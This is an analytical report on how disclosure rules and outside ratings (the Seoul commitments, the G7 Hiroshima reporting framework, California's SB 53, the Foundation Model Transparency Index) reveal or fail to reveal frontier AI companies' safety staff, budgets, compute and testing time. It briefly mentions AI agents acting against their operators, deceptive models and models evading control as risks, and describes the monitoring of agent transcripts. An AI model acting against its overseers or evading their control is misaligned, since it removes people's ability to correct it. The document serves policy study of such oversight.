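# Disclosure rules and external ratings as windows on AI companies' safety resources

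## What safety resources are and why outsiders cannot see them

Safety resources are the staff, money, computing power and testing time that a company gives to reducing severe risks from its AI models. These include the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, or that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) act against the wishes of the people running them. The most important companies here are the frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. They say they invest in safety, but outsiders rarely learn how many people, how much money or how many days of testing that involves.

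Anthropic acknowledged the problem in September 2026, when it published some measurements of its own research. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports the company's view that the public should know, as nearly as possible, what the laboratories know. The measurements covered how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. They did not cover safety staff, safety spending or testing time.

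### The four kinds of resource

Safety staff look for dangerous abilities in a model, build safeguards against them and review what AI agents have done. Some of this work is now automated. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for a further check, and about 50 of the most urgent go to human reviewers, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. These figures measure workload but don't show how many reviewers there are or what else they work on. Safety staff are usually counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two employees who each spend half their time on safety count as one.

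Safety budgets pay for salaries, outside testers, research grants and computing, but they are hard to isolate. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests why. The post lists research on safety and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) as in-house work, but gives no amount for it. Anthropic says it keeps this work in-house because it has commercial value as well as public benefit. A tool that detects deceptive behaviour in a model may also help engineers fix an ordinary product fault, so an accountant would have to decide which budget it belongs in. The post does give a figure of $200 million for studying AI's effects on jobs, but that is economic research and does little about severe risks.

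Compute is the computing power that a company uses to train, run or study its models, and at least some figures are available for it. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute between July 13 and 20, 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. A month later, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). These figures can't be used to rank the two companies, because Anthropic's is a share of one week's research total, while OpenAI's is an extra cost on top of other work.

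Testing time is the working time that evaluators, inside or outside the company, have with a model before its release. For example, an outside team that receives a model on a Monday and owes the company its findings by the Friday of the following week has ten working days, minus any time lost to broken access or a late change in the model. Public praise for a company's testing often doesn't mention how much time evaluators had. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, credits OpenAI with "strong external testing", a phrase that doesn't indicate how many days the testing took.

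### Why people want the figures, and what the figures leave out

A developer can go for years without a serious accident through either care or luck, and outsiders cannot tell which. But if a company promises safety and then gives too few resources to the people who do the work, the gap should appear in headcounts, budgets and test schedules well before any accident.

Some proposals for slowing AI development also depend on such numbers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that would set minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. Enforcing these minimums would require knowing the actual shares.

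In Gan's economic model, a laboratory divides a growing stock of compute among research that makes AI more capable, safety research, and service to customers. Moving compute from customers to safety research early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting danger is smaller. These results assume that safety compute reliably produces knowledge that reduces the hazard. Knowing what percentage of its compute a real company devotes to safety would not show whether this assumption holds for that company.

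The main limit of all resource figures is that they measure what goes into the work, not its quality. An example comes from METR, a research nonprofit and external evaluator (an outside organisation that tests companies' AI models and reviews their risk assessments). Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's case that its model Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of the model's ability to work on its own had become saturated, meaning that models scored so high that the tests could no longer distinguish a worrying model from a harmless one. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. A company could truthfully report thousands of hours spent running saturated tests, and the total would look generous even though the company had learned very little from them.

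IT之家 reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute spent on safety does not directly represent the company's overall effort. The caveat is self-serving but plausible, since reading transcripts or designing a test takes more thought than hardware. If so, a small compute share is weak evidence of neglect. A tiny staff or a three-day test window would be stronger evidence, because it is hard to see what could make up for the missing people or days. Large figures establish less, because they rule out only the crudest kind of neglect and do not show whether the work is good.

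### Descriptions, figures and checked figures

A company can disclose its safety resources as a description, such as "We have several safety teams," or as a figure, such as "We have 90 full-time equivalents working on safety." If half the staff left, the description would still be true as long as several teams remained. The figure would have to change, and a former employee who knew it was wrong could contradict it. Anthropic has given both a description, in mentioning its in-house safety research, and a figure, 6% of research compute.

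A checked figure is one that someone independent of the company has compared with the underlying records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how this might work for compute. Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, with the chip-hours used and the person or account responsible. It would then sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that do not, and publish each group's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. A third-party auditor would verify the disclosure. Even a checked percentage depends on what the company counts as safety work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) concede that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect measure.

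Anthropic's 6% figure comes only from the company. Its president, Daniela Amodei, writes about the company's progress more generally in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* that "I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, so that they can verify safety practices and monitor measurements like this one. If that happens, the compute share could become one of the first independently checked figures on safety resources at a frontier developer.

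### Three degrees of visibility

Who can see a figure is a separate question from whether anyone has checked it. A company may publish information, give it to a regulator in confidence, or keep it private and leave outsiders to infer what they can.

A reader looking for published information would normally start with two kinds of document. One is the safety framework, in which a company explains how it assesses and manages severe risks from its models, including which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, which introduced the idea in 2023, counts twelve developers with such a framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Anthropic with its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI with its Preparedness Framework. Each company writes its own framework and can change it. FLI thinks Anthropic retreated from earlier commitments to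 pause development in version 3.0 of its policy, and urges the company to reverse that change.

The other document is the system card, which a company publishes with a new model to describe the model's abilities, testing and safeguards. Unlike a framework, which covers the company's procedures in general, a system card covers one model. Outside reviewers rely on both. METR's review of the Anthropic risk report, for example, drew on the Opus 4.6 system card as part of its public evidence. Either document could include staff numbers or days of testing, but a company can also fill many pages of both with descriptions instead.

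A company may give a regulator confidential details that it would never publish, because competitors will not see them. Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice, a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI, give the AI Office a confidential risk report on each model, called a Model Report. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The public then has to trust the regulator to read the report and ask hard questions. Submitting a document to a regulator does not mean that the regulator has checked its contents. For example, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its planned sale of shares, states on its cover that neither the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the sale of shares to the public, nor any other regulator has ruled on the accuracy of the prospectus.

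When a company has neither published a figure nor reported it to a regulator, outsiders estimate it from proxies. They can use the number of safety papers a company publishes to estimate the size of its research staff, and its job advertisements to estimate its hiring plans. Both proxies can mislead, because a company whose researchers rarely publish will look understaffed, and one that advertises more posts than it fills will look better staffed than it is.

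Outsiders can make only a rough estimate of what Anthropic spends on compute for safety. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The 6% share can't be applied to that whole sum, because it covers only research and development, and much of the $10 billion may go on serving customers. If research took half of the spending and the July week was typical, safety compute would have cost about $300 million in the quarter. If research took a quarter, it would have cost about $150 million. The estimate also depends on what Anthropic counted as safety work.

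### How much frontier developers disclose in general

The broadest evidence on openness comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Each year, researchers score companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many products run, out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The largest remaining gaps in disclosure concern training data, compute, and what happens after a model's release.

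Part of the fall comes from a change in the measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) introduced new indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use their models and how companies monitor that use. Stanford CRFM, the research centre that hosts *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), adds that the researchers made several existing indicators stricter, so that a vague disclosure no longer earned a point. They also scored some companies for the first time, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. Newcomers with low scores would lower the average even if every other company stayed as open as before.

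New entrants cannot explain the drop at companies already in the index. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, as Stanford HAI notes in *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. Tougher indicators may account for some of that drop, but the published averages do not show how much. It seems safest to conclude that disclosure in 2025 was poor by a reasonable standard and to treat the size of the decline as uncertain. The index also covers far more than safety, so it provides background evidence about corporate habits but cannot replace a count of safety staff or testing days.

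Stanford HAI also concludes from the index that transparency depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, and less on incentives common to the whole industry. If so, one company's openness does not mean that others will follow, and a company that publishes a figure for its safety resources this year may stop next year.

Several governments and outside groups have tried to make disclosure less optional. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies made voluntary safety commitments, including one on resources. California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice followed, and an earlier draft of the Code contained numerical targets. FLI questions companies on topics that include their safety staff and grades the answers. The French nonprofit SaferAI rates the commitments in companies' safety frameworks. Separately, OpenAI publicly pledged compute for safety research, and the press later reported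 that its testing times were short.

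## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and their promise of sufficient resources

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, sixteen AI companies promised to assign "sufficient resources" to managing severe risks from their models. The British and South Korean governments announced this voluntary agreement on 21 May 2024 at the summit they co-hosted in Seoul. The UK government said the commitments built on earlier voluntary agreements, including those from the Bletchley Park summit six months before and the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, which the G7 countries had adopted in 2023.

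AGORA's archived *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the sixteen original signatories. Ten were North American: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more companies had joined by 7 February 2025, a few days before the next summit in Paris, bringing the total to twenty. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named them as Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai.

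### The clauses on resources and openness

The agreement has eight numbered commitments. In the first four, companies agree to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they will stay below those thresholds, and decide in advance what they will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, they promise not to develop or release the model. In commitment V, they promise to "continually invest" in their ability to do these things. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit.

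Only Commitment VI mentions resources. In it, companies promise to adhere to commitments I to V, including by "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do so". The clause does not specify a kind of resource, so it could cover staff, money, compute and testing time.

Under commitment VII, companies promise "public transparency" on how they implement commitments I to VI. They may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, but only if the harm would be "disproportionate to the societal benefit". They "should still share" the fuller details with trusted actors, such as the government of the country where they are headquartered, "as appropriate". "Should" is weaker than the "will" that introduces the promise of public transparency.

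A company could reasonably use these exceptions to withhold some resource figures. The number of people guarding its model weights (the files that contain a trained model) might help a thief plan an attack. A breakdown of its compute might help a competitor work out what it is training. The danger in publishing the total number of staff who test models for severe risks is less clear. But each company decides how to weigh the harm against the benefit, and if it shares a figure only with its government, the public may never learn that the figure exists.

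In Commitment VIII, companies promise to explain how outsiders, including governments, academics and the public, take part in assessing the risks of their AI, the adequacy of their safety frameworks and whether they follow those frameworks. The wording is "how, if at all", so a company can keep this commitment by explaining that no outsider takes part. The commitment does not require a company to let anyone check its staffing or budgets.

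### Does a company have to account for its resources in public?

Read literally, commitments VI and VII together require a public account of whether a company's safety resources are sufficient. Commitment VI includes assigning sufficient resources, and the promise of public transparency in commitment VII covers all of commitment VI. To show that it has kept the promise, a company must therefore explain what resources it has assigned and why it considers them sufficient. It can leave out any part of the explanation it thinks is too sensitive to publish, but it should still give those details to a trusted actor.

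On a looser reading, a company only has to describe its governance. It might name the executive responsible for its safety framework, describe the committee that reviews new models, and consider that adequate transparency about commitment VI. The grammar gives this reading some support, because "to do so" could refer to developing and reviewing governance frameworks instead of adhering to commitments I to V. The law firm Freshfields also ties the resources to the governance frameworks in its summary of the clause. On this reading, a company would have to pay for a good compliance office but would have promised nothing about the size of its testing teams.

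The text supports the literal reading better. The main verb of commitment VI is "adhere", and the rest of the sentence lists ways of adhering, so the resources are most naturally those a company needs to carry out commitments I to V. The commitment also lists resources separately from roles and responsibilities, so a company that describes only who is in charge has left out one of the three things it promised to assign. Even if Freshfields is right about the grammar, the company would still need to describe the resources behind its governance.

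However, neither clause requires a number. A company could state that its evaluators finished every test required by its safety framework before each release in the past year, and that no release went ahead while they were asking for more time. Unlike the statement "We have dedicated safety teams," this would explain how the resources were sufficient, arguably better than a headcount would, because it connects them to the work.

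Commitment V strengthens the case for regular updates. If a company promises to invest continually and to be open about how it does so, a description from the year it signed will soon be out of date. However, the signatories agreed that their approaches to all eight commitments might evolve, provided that they publicly explained the changes and their reasons.

### What "sufficient" leaves open

The signatories did not define "sufficient". They set no minimum number of staff or share of spending, and they did not say who judges whether the resources are enough. The only standard in the text is the work the resources are for, and each company determines much of that work in its own safety framework.

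Suppose a company promises to test every new model for severe risks, releases six models a year, and needs five people for four weeks to test each one. It needs 120 person-weeks of testing a year, or between two and three full-time staff. If it then rewrites its framework so that only its two most powerful models need the full tests, it needs only 40 person-weeks, less than one full-time job. Its resources are sufficient in both cases, although it does a third as much testing in the second. A company can therefore meet the standard by promising less instead of spending more. Commitments I to IV limit how much it can scale back its promises, since it must still assess its models and set thresholds, but they don't specify how thorough the assessment has to be.

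The example also simplifies the problem by measuring work only in person-weeks. Twenty people may not be able to do in one week what five people could do in four, because some tests need repeated attempts or time to analyse the results. An explanation of why resources are sufficient would have to cover the schedule as well as the staff.

No body has the power to enforce the Seoul commitments. In July 2025 a member of the British Parliament asked how the government was ensuring that signatories honoured them. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that its AI Security Institute was discussing safety frameworks with all major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Clark mentioned no inspections or penalties. The government might still learn a great deal about companies' safety resources from these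 discussions, but a company that refused to discuss its resources would face no sanction under the Seoul text.

Companies had already been slow to keep one voluntary promise. At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When the magazine asked the responsible British department whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

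### What independent trackers have counted

Trackers have focused on whether each company published a safety framework, the promise that is easiest to check. In the latest count, from December 2025, METR found that twelve of the twenty signatories had done so. The deadline had passed ten months earlier.

The list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that six signatories had published no framework: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI). The remaining two are harder to classify. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The total changes by one depending on whether Samsung's document counts.

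The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, shows similar timing. Its second update (2025) counted at least twelve companies with frameworks in November 2025 and noted that the number had more than doubled during the year. If the total was twelve, fewer than six companies had a framework when the year began, seven months after Seoul. Most of the frameworks therefore appeared close to the Paris deadline or after it. The deadline probably helped, although the companies may also have been preparing for legislation.

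Neither count shows whether companies have met the resource clause. METR records whether a framework exists and warns that listing a document does not mean endorsing its substance, so a company could appear among the twelve with a framework that never mentions staff or budgets. SaferAI does rate the contents of frameworks, but its raters cannot tell from a written promise what the company spent on keeping it.

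A first test of the clause would not be very difficult. A tracker could check whether each of the twenty companies has published any statement about the resources behind commitments I to V, whether it explains why those resources are enough, and whether it has invoked one of the exceptions. This would separate the companies that have tried to address the clause from those that have ignored it, though it would not establish that their statements were true.

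### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7's Hiroshima process comes closer to such a check because it gives companies a common questionnaire. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, launched the questionnaire in February 2025 so that developers could report publicly on how they follow the Hiroshima Code of Conduct. Participation is voluntary. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025. Each organisation answered 39 questions in seven sections.

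The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has a section on research and investment in AI safety. Question 6a begins "How does your organization advance research and investment" and then lists subjects that include security, safety, interpretability and fairness. Question 6c is about taking part in projects and investments that support safety and tools for evaluating risk. The OECD asks companies how they invest in safety research, but no question in the section asks for an amount of money, a number of staff or a quantity of compute.

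In OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, from April 2025, the answer to question 6a states, "We invest heavily in internal research focused on the safe deployment of frontier models". It describes red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), interpretability, and grants to outside researchers without giving any figures. For 6c, OpenAI refers readers to an earlier answer about labelling AI-generated content. That answer mentions a $2 million fund that OpenAI set up with Microsoft, but the fund supports public education about AI.

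Google's answer has more numbers. The company writes in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it has "published more than 300 papers on responsible AI topics". This is a loose proxy for the size of its research effort, because responsible AI includes subjects such as health equity and bias as well as severe risks. Google also mentions the AI Safety Fund, which it created with other companies and which started with $10 million for independent researchers. It doesn't state its share of the money or how long the fund would take to spend it, so readers can't work out an annual safety budget from the figure.

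Elsewhere in the report, Google says it has committed $120 million to AI education and training around the world, so companies evidently have no general objection to publishing amounts. The cost of a training programme is easier to work out than the cost of safety research, but the programme is also easier to publicise.

The most useful detail in Google's report is that some of the outside groups that tested its model Gemini 1.5 worked on it full-time, while others gave it one or two days a week. Google does not say how many weeks the testing lasted or how many groups took part, so the total testing time is unknown. The time the groups spent may also differ from how much access Google offered them.

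Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mostly refers readers to the company's Transparency Hub, a website about its safety practices. Its answer to question 6a cites five sections of the hub and gives no figure. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is much longer. Its answer to 6a includes a fellowship programme with 13 research collaborations and 24 outside fellows, but no safety budget or headcount. One of the 13 projects studies how to regulate AI, so even these numbers are not an exact count of work on severe risks.

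Such answers are hard to compare. Bogen and colleagues found that the reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages and that about a third relied heavily on links to other sources. Some companies wrote only about the whole organisation, while others also gave details of particular models. The open format let very different organisations take part, from telecommunications operators to firms with fewer than ten employees, but readers cannot tell from Google's 300 papers and Microsoft's 24 fellows which company does more. Answers would be much easier to compare if the OECD asked for the number of full-time equivalents working on severe risks and defined the term.

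The OECD has since revised the questionnaire. Version 2.0, launched on 28 May 2026, has a simpler structure and separates model developers from companies that only use models (OECD, 2026). More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it. On 2 October the OECD published 31 reports, including new ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere. The answers described above come from the first round and may not reflect the companies' current position.

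The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires companies to attest that their information is accurate to the best of their knowledge. OECD staff then check that the company is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they "will not assess or verify the substance". They may privately ask for supporting information. The OECD can also remove a company from its public list for knowingly giving inaccurate information or for acting in a way that doesn't match its report. The Seoul agreement contains no comparable sanction. But removal depends on someone showing that an answer was wrong, which would be very hard when a company claims to "invest heavily" in safety but has never stated an amount.

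## California's SB 53: published frameworks without resource figures

The Seoul commitments had no legal force, but California has since made some of them law. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek a fine from a company that does not. The law does not require companies to disclose how many people or how much money, compute or testing time they devote to safety.

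Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and it took effect in January 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The new act relies mainly on disclosure. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the legislature dropped several of the earlier bill's most disputed provisions, including a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely.

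*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning. Companies hold much of the expertise, so they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain powers to verify what they say. However, a company can meet the disclosure rules without giving the state any safety resource figures to verify.

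### Whom the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes. For example, the law applies if a company trains a model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations and later refines it with another 0.3 × 10^26.

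A company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer", with much heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about severe risks, but do not need a safety framework.

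Both thresholds measure a company's resources. Legislators also wanted outsiders to be able to tell whether the law covers a company. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider how easily outsiders could verify whether a company meets them.

The act provides for a report on the cost and workforce of CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, if the state funds that work. Legislators therefore knew how to ask for figures on compute, money and staff, but they did not ask companies for these figures about safety.

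### What a framework must describe

Section 22757.12 contains most of the disclosure rules. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten topics. Four cover how the company uses recognised standards and best practices, sets and tests thresholds for dangerous abilities, reduces the risks it finds, and reviews that work before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The other six are outside assessment, updates to the framework, security for unreleased model weights, serious incidents, internal governance, and risks from the company's own use of its models.

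The law limits these duties to catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

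Two of the ten topics come close to covering resources. Under (a)(5), a company must describe how it approaches "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. It could describe an approach, such as inviting outside specialists to test a model whenever the company's own tests suggest a dangerous ability, without naming the specialists or saying how many days they have for testing.

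Under (a)(9), the company must describe how it approaches "instituting internal governance practices" to ensure it carries out the other processes. It might explain that a committee of senior staff reviews every release and that an executive reports to the board. A reader would learn who makes the decision but not how many people prepared the evidence. The clause doesn't mention resources, whereas the Seoul text lists "sufficient resources" beside roles and responsibilities.

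It is reasonable to argue that governance practices cannot "ensure implementation" without enough staff, so an honest description of them has to cover staffing. But this is a stronger reason for a company to explain how it decides on staffing than to publish a number. For example, the company could explain that the head of safety testing can delay a release if the team needs more time.

How much detail a framework needs is still unsettled. Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors list it among the choices California faces as it implements the act, along with which companies to cover and how to sort information about incidents. But state officials have limited power to decide it. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the final bill removed the attorney general's power to make rules, leaving the Department of Technology to send recommendations to the legislature. The attorney general could still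 argue in court that a very thin framework was not a "compliant document", the phrase in the penalty clause. But legislators would probably have to amend the act to require a standard table of safety staff and compute.

Companies' responses to another California disclosure law suggest how they respond when a law is unclear about how much detail it requires. AB 2013 requires developers to publish documentation about the data they use to train generative AI. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI describes the disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic as high-level and general, especially OpenAI's. xAI has challenged the law under the Fifth Amendment, which restricts the taking of private property, and the institute says this claim depends partly on whether AB 2013 forces companies to reveal trade secrets. A rule requiring a detailed breakdown of safety compute could draw the same two responses,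 with some companies answering in generalities and others suing.

### Reports on each model and on internal use

When a company releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report. A small developer's report is little more than a product description, with the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put this in a system card.

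The word "extent" is the closest the act comes to requiring information about testing time. Suppose three outside organisations each have access to a nearly finished model for 15 working days. The developer could report 45 evaluator-days of access, which a reader could compare with the figure for its previous model. It could also write that three independent organisations tested the model before release, which would be just as true if each had had it for one afternoon. The act doesn't specify a unit of measurement, so a company could argue that either statement describes the extent of the outsiders' involvement.

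Large developers also have to consider risks from models they use internally, perhaps before any release. They must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing. These summaries are confidential. A company could include the number of people who monitor its internal AI agents, but the act requires only a summary of the assessment.

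| Document | Who must produce it | Who receives it | Closest it comes to resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Approach to outside assessment and internal governance |
| Transparency report on a model | All frontier developers, with risk summaries only from large ones | The public | Extent of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing specific |
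| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing specific |

The act encourages companies to match or exceed industry best practice in their transparency reports, but offers no reward for doing so.

### False statements and resource claims

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. This ban isn't limited to the documents that the act requires, so it could apply to a claim about safety resources in a blog post or an interview. The act also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks.

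OpenAI made such a claim in August 2026, while tightening security around the training and testing of its models. Fortune (2026) reported that the company said the new safeguards had needed "substantial engineering work" and "require meaningful compute". This would be hard to disprove because "meaningful" doesn't specify a minimum amount. OpenAI's separate estimate that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs would be easier to disprove. If its records showed 2%, the state could ask the company to explain the difference.

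Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one July week must likewise be honest, but it does not commit the company to maintaining that share in August. Anthropic would take on such a duty only by putting a minimum in its framework.

The ban exempts statements that a company makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances. This matters for resource figures because the boundaries of safety work are unclear. A company that explains its definition and applies it consistently has a good defence even if a critic's total is much lower. The defence would be weaker if the company widened the definition only after finding its original total embarrassing.

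### Redactions, whistleblowers and confidential reports

A company may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. These requirements improve on the Seoul exceptions. If a company deletes the number of staff guarding its model weights, readers should at least learn that it removed a staffing figure for security reasons, and an investigator could later ask for the original.

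However, the five-year retention rule covers only information that the company redacts from a document. If the company never writes a staffing figure into its framework, it has nothing to redact, explain or keep.

Employees may therefore be the best source of information about safety resources. The act forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority over the problem. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

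A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The San Francisco Public Press reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) that late amendments had narrowed who qualified. The definition fits a safety tester with too little time. An accountant who sees the safety budget shrink, or an engineer who assigns chips to research teams, may know the figures better but fits the definition less well. Those employees can still use California's older general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

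The public may learn little from these reports. Employee reports to the attorney general, incident reports and assessments of risk from internal use are all exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual summaries, but these will be anonymised and combine information from different companies. Readers might learn from a summary that employees at frontier developers had complained about short testing times, but not which developers.

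Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under the act. A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to publish or submit a required document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework.

### A company promises 15% and delivers 8%

Suppose a large developer writes in its framework that "at least 15% of research compute goes to safety". The following year, it uses 100 million chip-hours for research and gives 8 million of them to safety, little more than half of the 15 million it promised.

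The company has broken its own framework, which is a violation even if it never claims to have reached 15%. The good-faith exception does not excuse this, because it covers statements, not failures to follow the framework. A court might still impose a smaller fine if the mistake was honest.

If the company also writes in a system card that it has kept every commitment in its framework, it may commit a second violation by misleading the public about its compliance. Good faith does matter for this violation. The company could defend the statement if its staff had honestly arrived at 15% by counting general reliability testing as safety work and that definition was reasonable, but not if its executives had seen the 8% figure before they approved the text.

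Omitting a figure is harder to punish than misstating one. The transparency report must summarise the steps a company took to follow its framework "with respect to the frontier model". The company could leave out the share of compute it gives to safety, arguing that its annual division of compute concerns the whole business and not a particular model.

The company could also lower the promise by revising its framework, which it may do at any time if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If it had replaced 15% with 8% before the year began, it would have broken no promise. If it made the change in December, the attorney general could argue that the old promise applied for most of the year. The act doesn't specify whether a commitment without a stated period applies to each day, each quarter or the year as a whole, so the company should have stated the period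 in its framework.

The engineers who schedule computing jobs would probably notice the shortfall, as would finance staff and any safety researchers whose requests for chips the company had turned down. The board might see the figures too. Outside evaluators probably would not notice it, because access to a model does not include access to the company's computing logs. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of risk assessments, which need not mention compute. The public would depend on an employee to speak out or an official to investigate.

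The fine would be small compared with the savings. On the earlier rough estimates of Anthropic's research compute, seven percentage points would be worth roughly $175 million to $350 million a quarter, or $700 million to $1.4 billion a year. Even if the attorney general established ten separate violations, the maximum penalty would be $10 million.

A cautious company would still have reasons to leave out the number. If it promised 15% of its compute to safety research and delivered 8%, a lawsuit could force executives to hand over internal records and answer questions about them in public, and a rival or campaigner could cite the shortfall for years. The same shortfall would be difficult to call a violation if the framework said only that the company "dedicates substantial compute to safety research". The act does not require a number, so the company's lawyers can remove this risk by leaving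 it out.

Even a company that takes safety seriously might break a promise to devote a fixed percentage of its research compute to safety. For example, it might use 100 units of research compute, 15 of them for safety, and then start a very large training run that raises the total to 200, while increasing safety compute to 20. Its safety compute would have grown by a third, but the share would have fallen from 15% to 10%, breaking the promise.

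### Could a number be worth the risk?

A company might want to publish a minimum figure for its safety resources precisely because the state could punish it for falling short. Any developer can claim to take safety seriously, but a binding minimum is riskier for one that plans to neglect safety than for one that plans to exceed the minimum. Publishing the figure therefore gives outsiders some evidence of the company's intentions. That could help it recruit safety researchers or reassure business customers, who otherwise have to rely on similar claims from every developer.

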